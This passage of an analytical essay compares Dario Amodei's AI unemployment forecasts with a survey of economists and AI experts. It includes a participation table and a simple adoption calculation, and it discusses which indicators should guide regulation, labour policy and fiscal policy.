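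The economists forecast 6 percent unemployment in 2030 under rapid progress, much lower than the rate Amodei warned of, but they also expect many people to leave the labour force. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of adults who have a job, which is participation × (1 − unemployment rate). Amodei gave no figure for participation, so the last two rows use the economists' participation forecast for slow progress.

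| | Participation | Unemployment | Adults with a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | 62.6% | 4% | 60.1% |
| Economists, 2030, slow progress | 61.5% | 5% | 58.4% |
| Economists, 2030, rapid progress | 59.3% | 6% | 55.7% |
| Economists, 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 6% | 51.7% |
| Amodei, low end | 61.5% | 10% | 55.4% |
| Amodei, high end | 61.5% | 20% | 49.2% |

By this measure, the low end of Amodei's range almost matches what the economists expect for 2030 if progress is rapid. Amodei and the economists disagree about how likely such an outcome is, and about whether people without jobs would keep looking for one. The high end of his range would leave fewer adults in work by 2030 than the economists expect by 2050, even under rapid progress.

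Few of the AI experts Karger and colleagues surveyed seem to expect unemployment as high as Amodei does. Their median unemployment forecast for 2030 under rapid progress was 7 percent. The median economist gave about a 10 percent chance that unemployment would reach 9.9 percent in that scenario. This evidence is inconclusive because only 27 of the AI experts worked in the industry, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their rapid scenario may fall short of the AI that some industry leaders expect.

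Other prominent forecasts are harder to check. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Altman wrote in June 2025 that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world became much richer. Neither statement includes a number or a year. Goldman Sachs gave figures in March 2023, which Cunningham lists as 7 percent of American employment substituted by AI and 63 percent complemented by it. But people whose work AI takes over can find other jobs, so this isn't a forecast that total employment will fall by 7 percent.

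### Old precedents and missing steps

The economists rely heavily on evidence from past technologies, which left displaced workers plenty of other work. The rapid scenario assumes that AI and robots can do most mental and physical tasks for no more than it costs to employ a person, which removes much of that other work.

Some of the economists' answers seem inconsistent with that assumption. Under rapid progress, they expect white-collar jobs to make up about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, the same share as today, even though AI would by then have been able to do the work of bookkeepers, paralegals and chief executives for twenty years. Assuming rapid progress also barely changed how they ranked occupations by expected employment growth up to 2030. Many of them may not have fully accepted the scenario. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too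 close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

The best argument for the economists' forecasts is that employers don't necessarily adopt AI as soon as it can do a job. Under rapid progress, the economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They expect displaced workers to move into care and services, which would reach 57 percent of the labour force by 2050. That is plausible if people prefer to be looked after by other people, even when robots could do the work. They also expect labour's share of output to fall by about ten percentage points, so much of AI's effect would show up in pay instead of employment. These arguments make a good case for small employment effects by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had two decades to adopt systems that cost no more than their staff.

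Forecasts like Amodei's tend to have the opposite fault, because they go from what AI can do to mass unemployment without saying how fast firms will adopt it or where displaced workers will go. Suppose AI can do half of all paid work by 2030, firms have handed over 30 percent of that half, and 40 percent of the people displaced are still looking for a job. Unemployment then rises by

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6 percentage points

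which takes it from 4 to 10 percent. If firms have handed over only 10 percent of the work that AI can do, unemployment rises by 2 points. To reach 20 percent unemployment, they would have to hand over 80 percent of it within five years. All three results assume exactly the same AI.

The last number in the calculation depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. People inside AI companies see new models months before anyone else, so their views on AI's abilities deserve extra weight. But early access gives them no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals will change or how many more legal contracts people would buy at a tenth of the price.

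### Which threshold suits which decision

A regulator deciding when an AI developer needs stronger safeguards should use a capability threshold, because AI can cause harm before it has any economic effect. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether a new ability changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They also suggest two signs that plans based on long timelines need revising. The first is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the second is AI having automated more than half of AI research. At the current pace, the first sign may appear soon.

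Sarma and colleagues advise that labour policy respond to observed effects, and the survey results support this advice. Even on the assumption that progress is rapid, the median economist's 80 percent range for labour force participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent. A labour ministry that knew what AI could do would therefore still know very little about how many people will need help.

Waiting for effects is risky if they arrive quickly, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that there may be no time to watch and adjust if AGI comes in the late 2020s. The choice of statistic matters because hiring of young people in exposed occupations seems to react much earlier than national participation, which changes slowly and has many causes. A government could also pass a law in advance that takes effect only when an agreed statistic reaches a set level. This would avoid both an expensive programme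 that nobody needs and a long debate after people have lost their jobs.

Retraining is an obvious candidate for such a law. Karger and colleagues described a scheme to pay displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for approved courses, for up to two years. Seventy-two percent of the economists surveyed supported it, more than supported any of the other five policies. The economists expected it to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point under rapid progress, although several doubted that retraining could keep pace with AI. Help would also come late if a two-year course started only after participation had fallen.

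A finance ministry has more reason to watch labour's share of output than the employment rate. The economists expect that share to fall from 55 to 45 percent by 2050 under rapid progress. If it does, a government that relies on taxing wages could lose much of its revenue while most adults still have jobs.

These national figures are too broad for a student choosing a course, who needs to know whether AI will be able to do the work of a particular occupation, how soon employers will use it, and whether they will still hire beginners. The student can learn at most the first of these from a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030.
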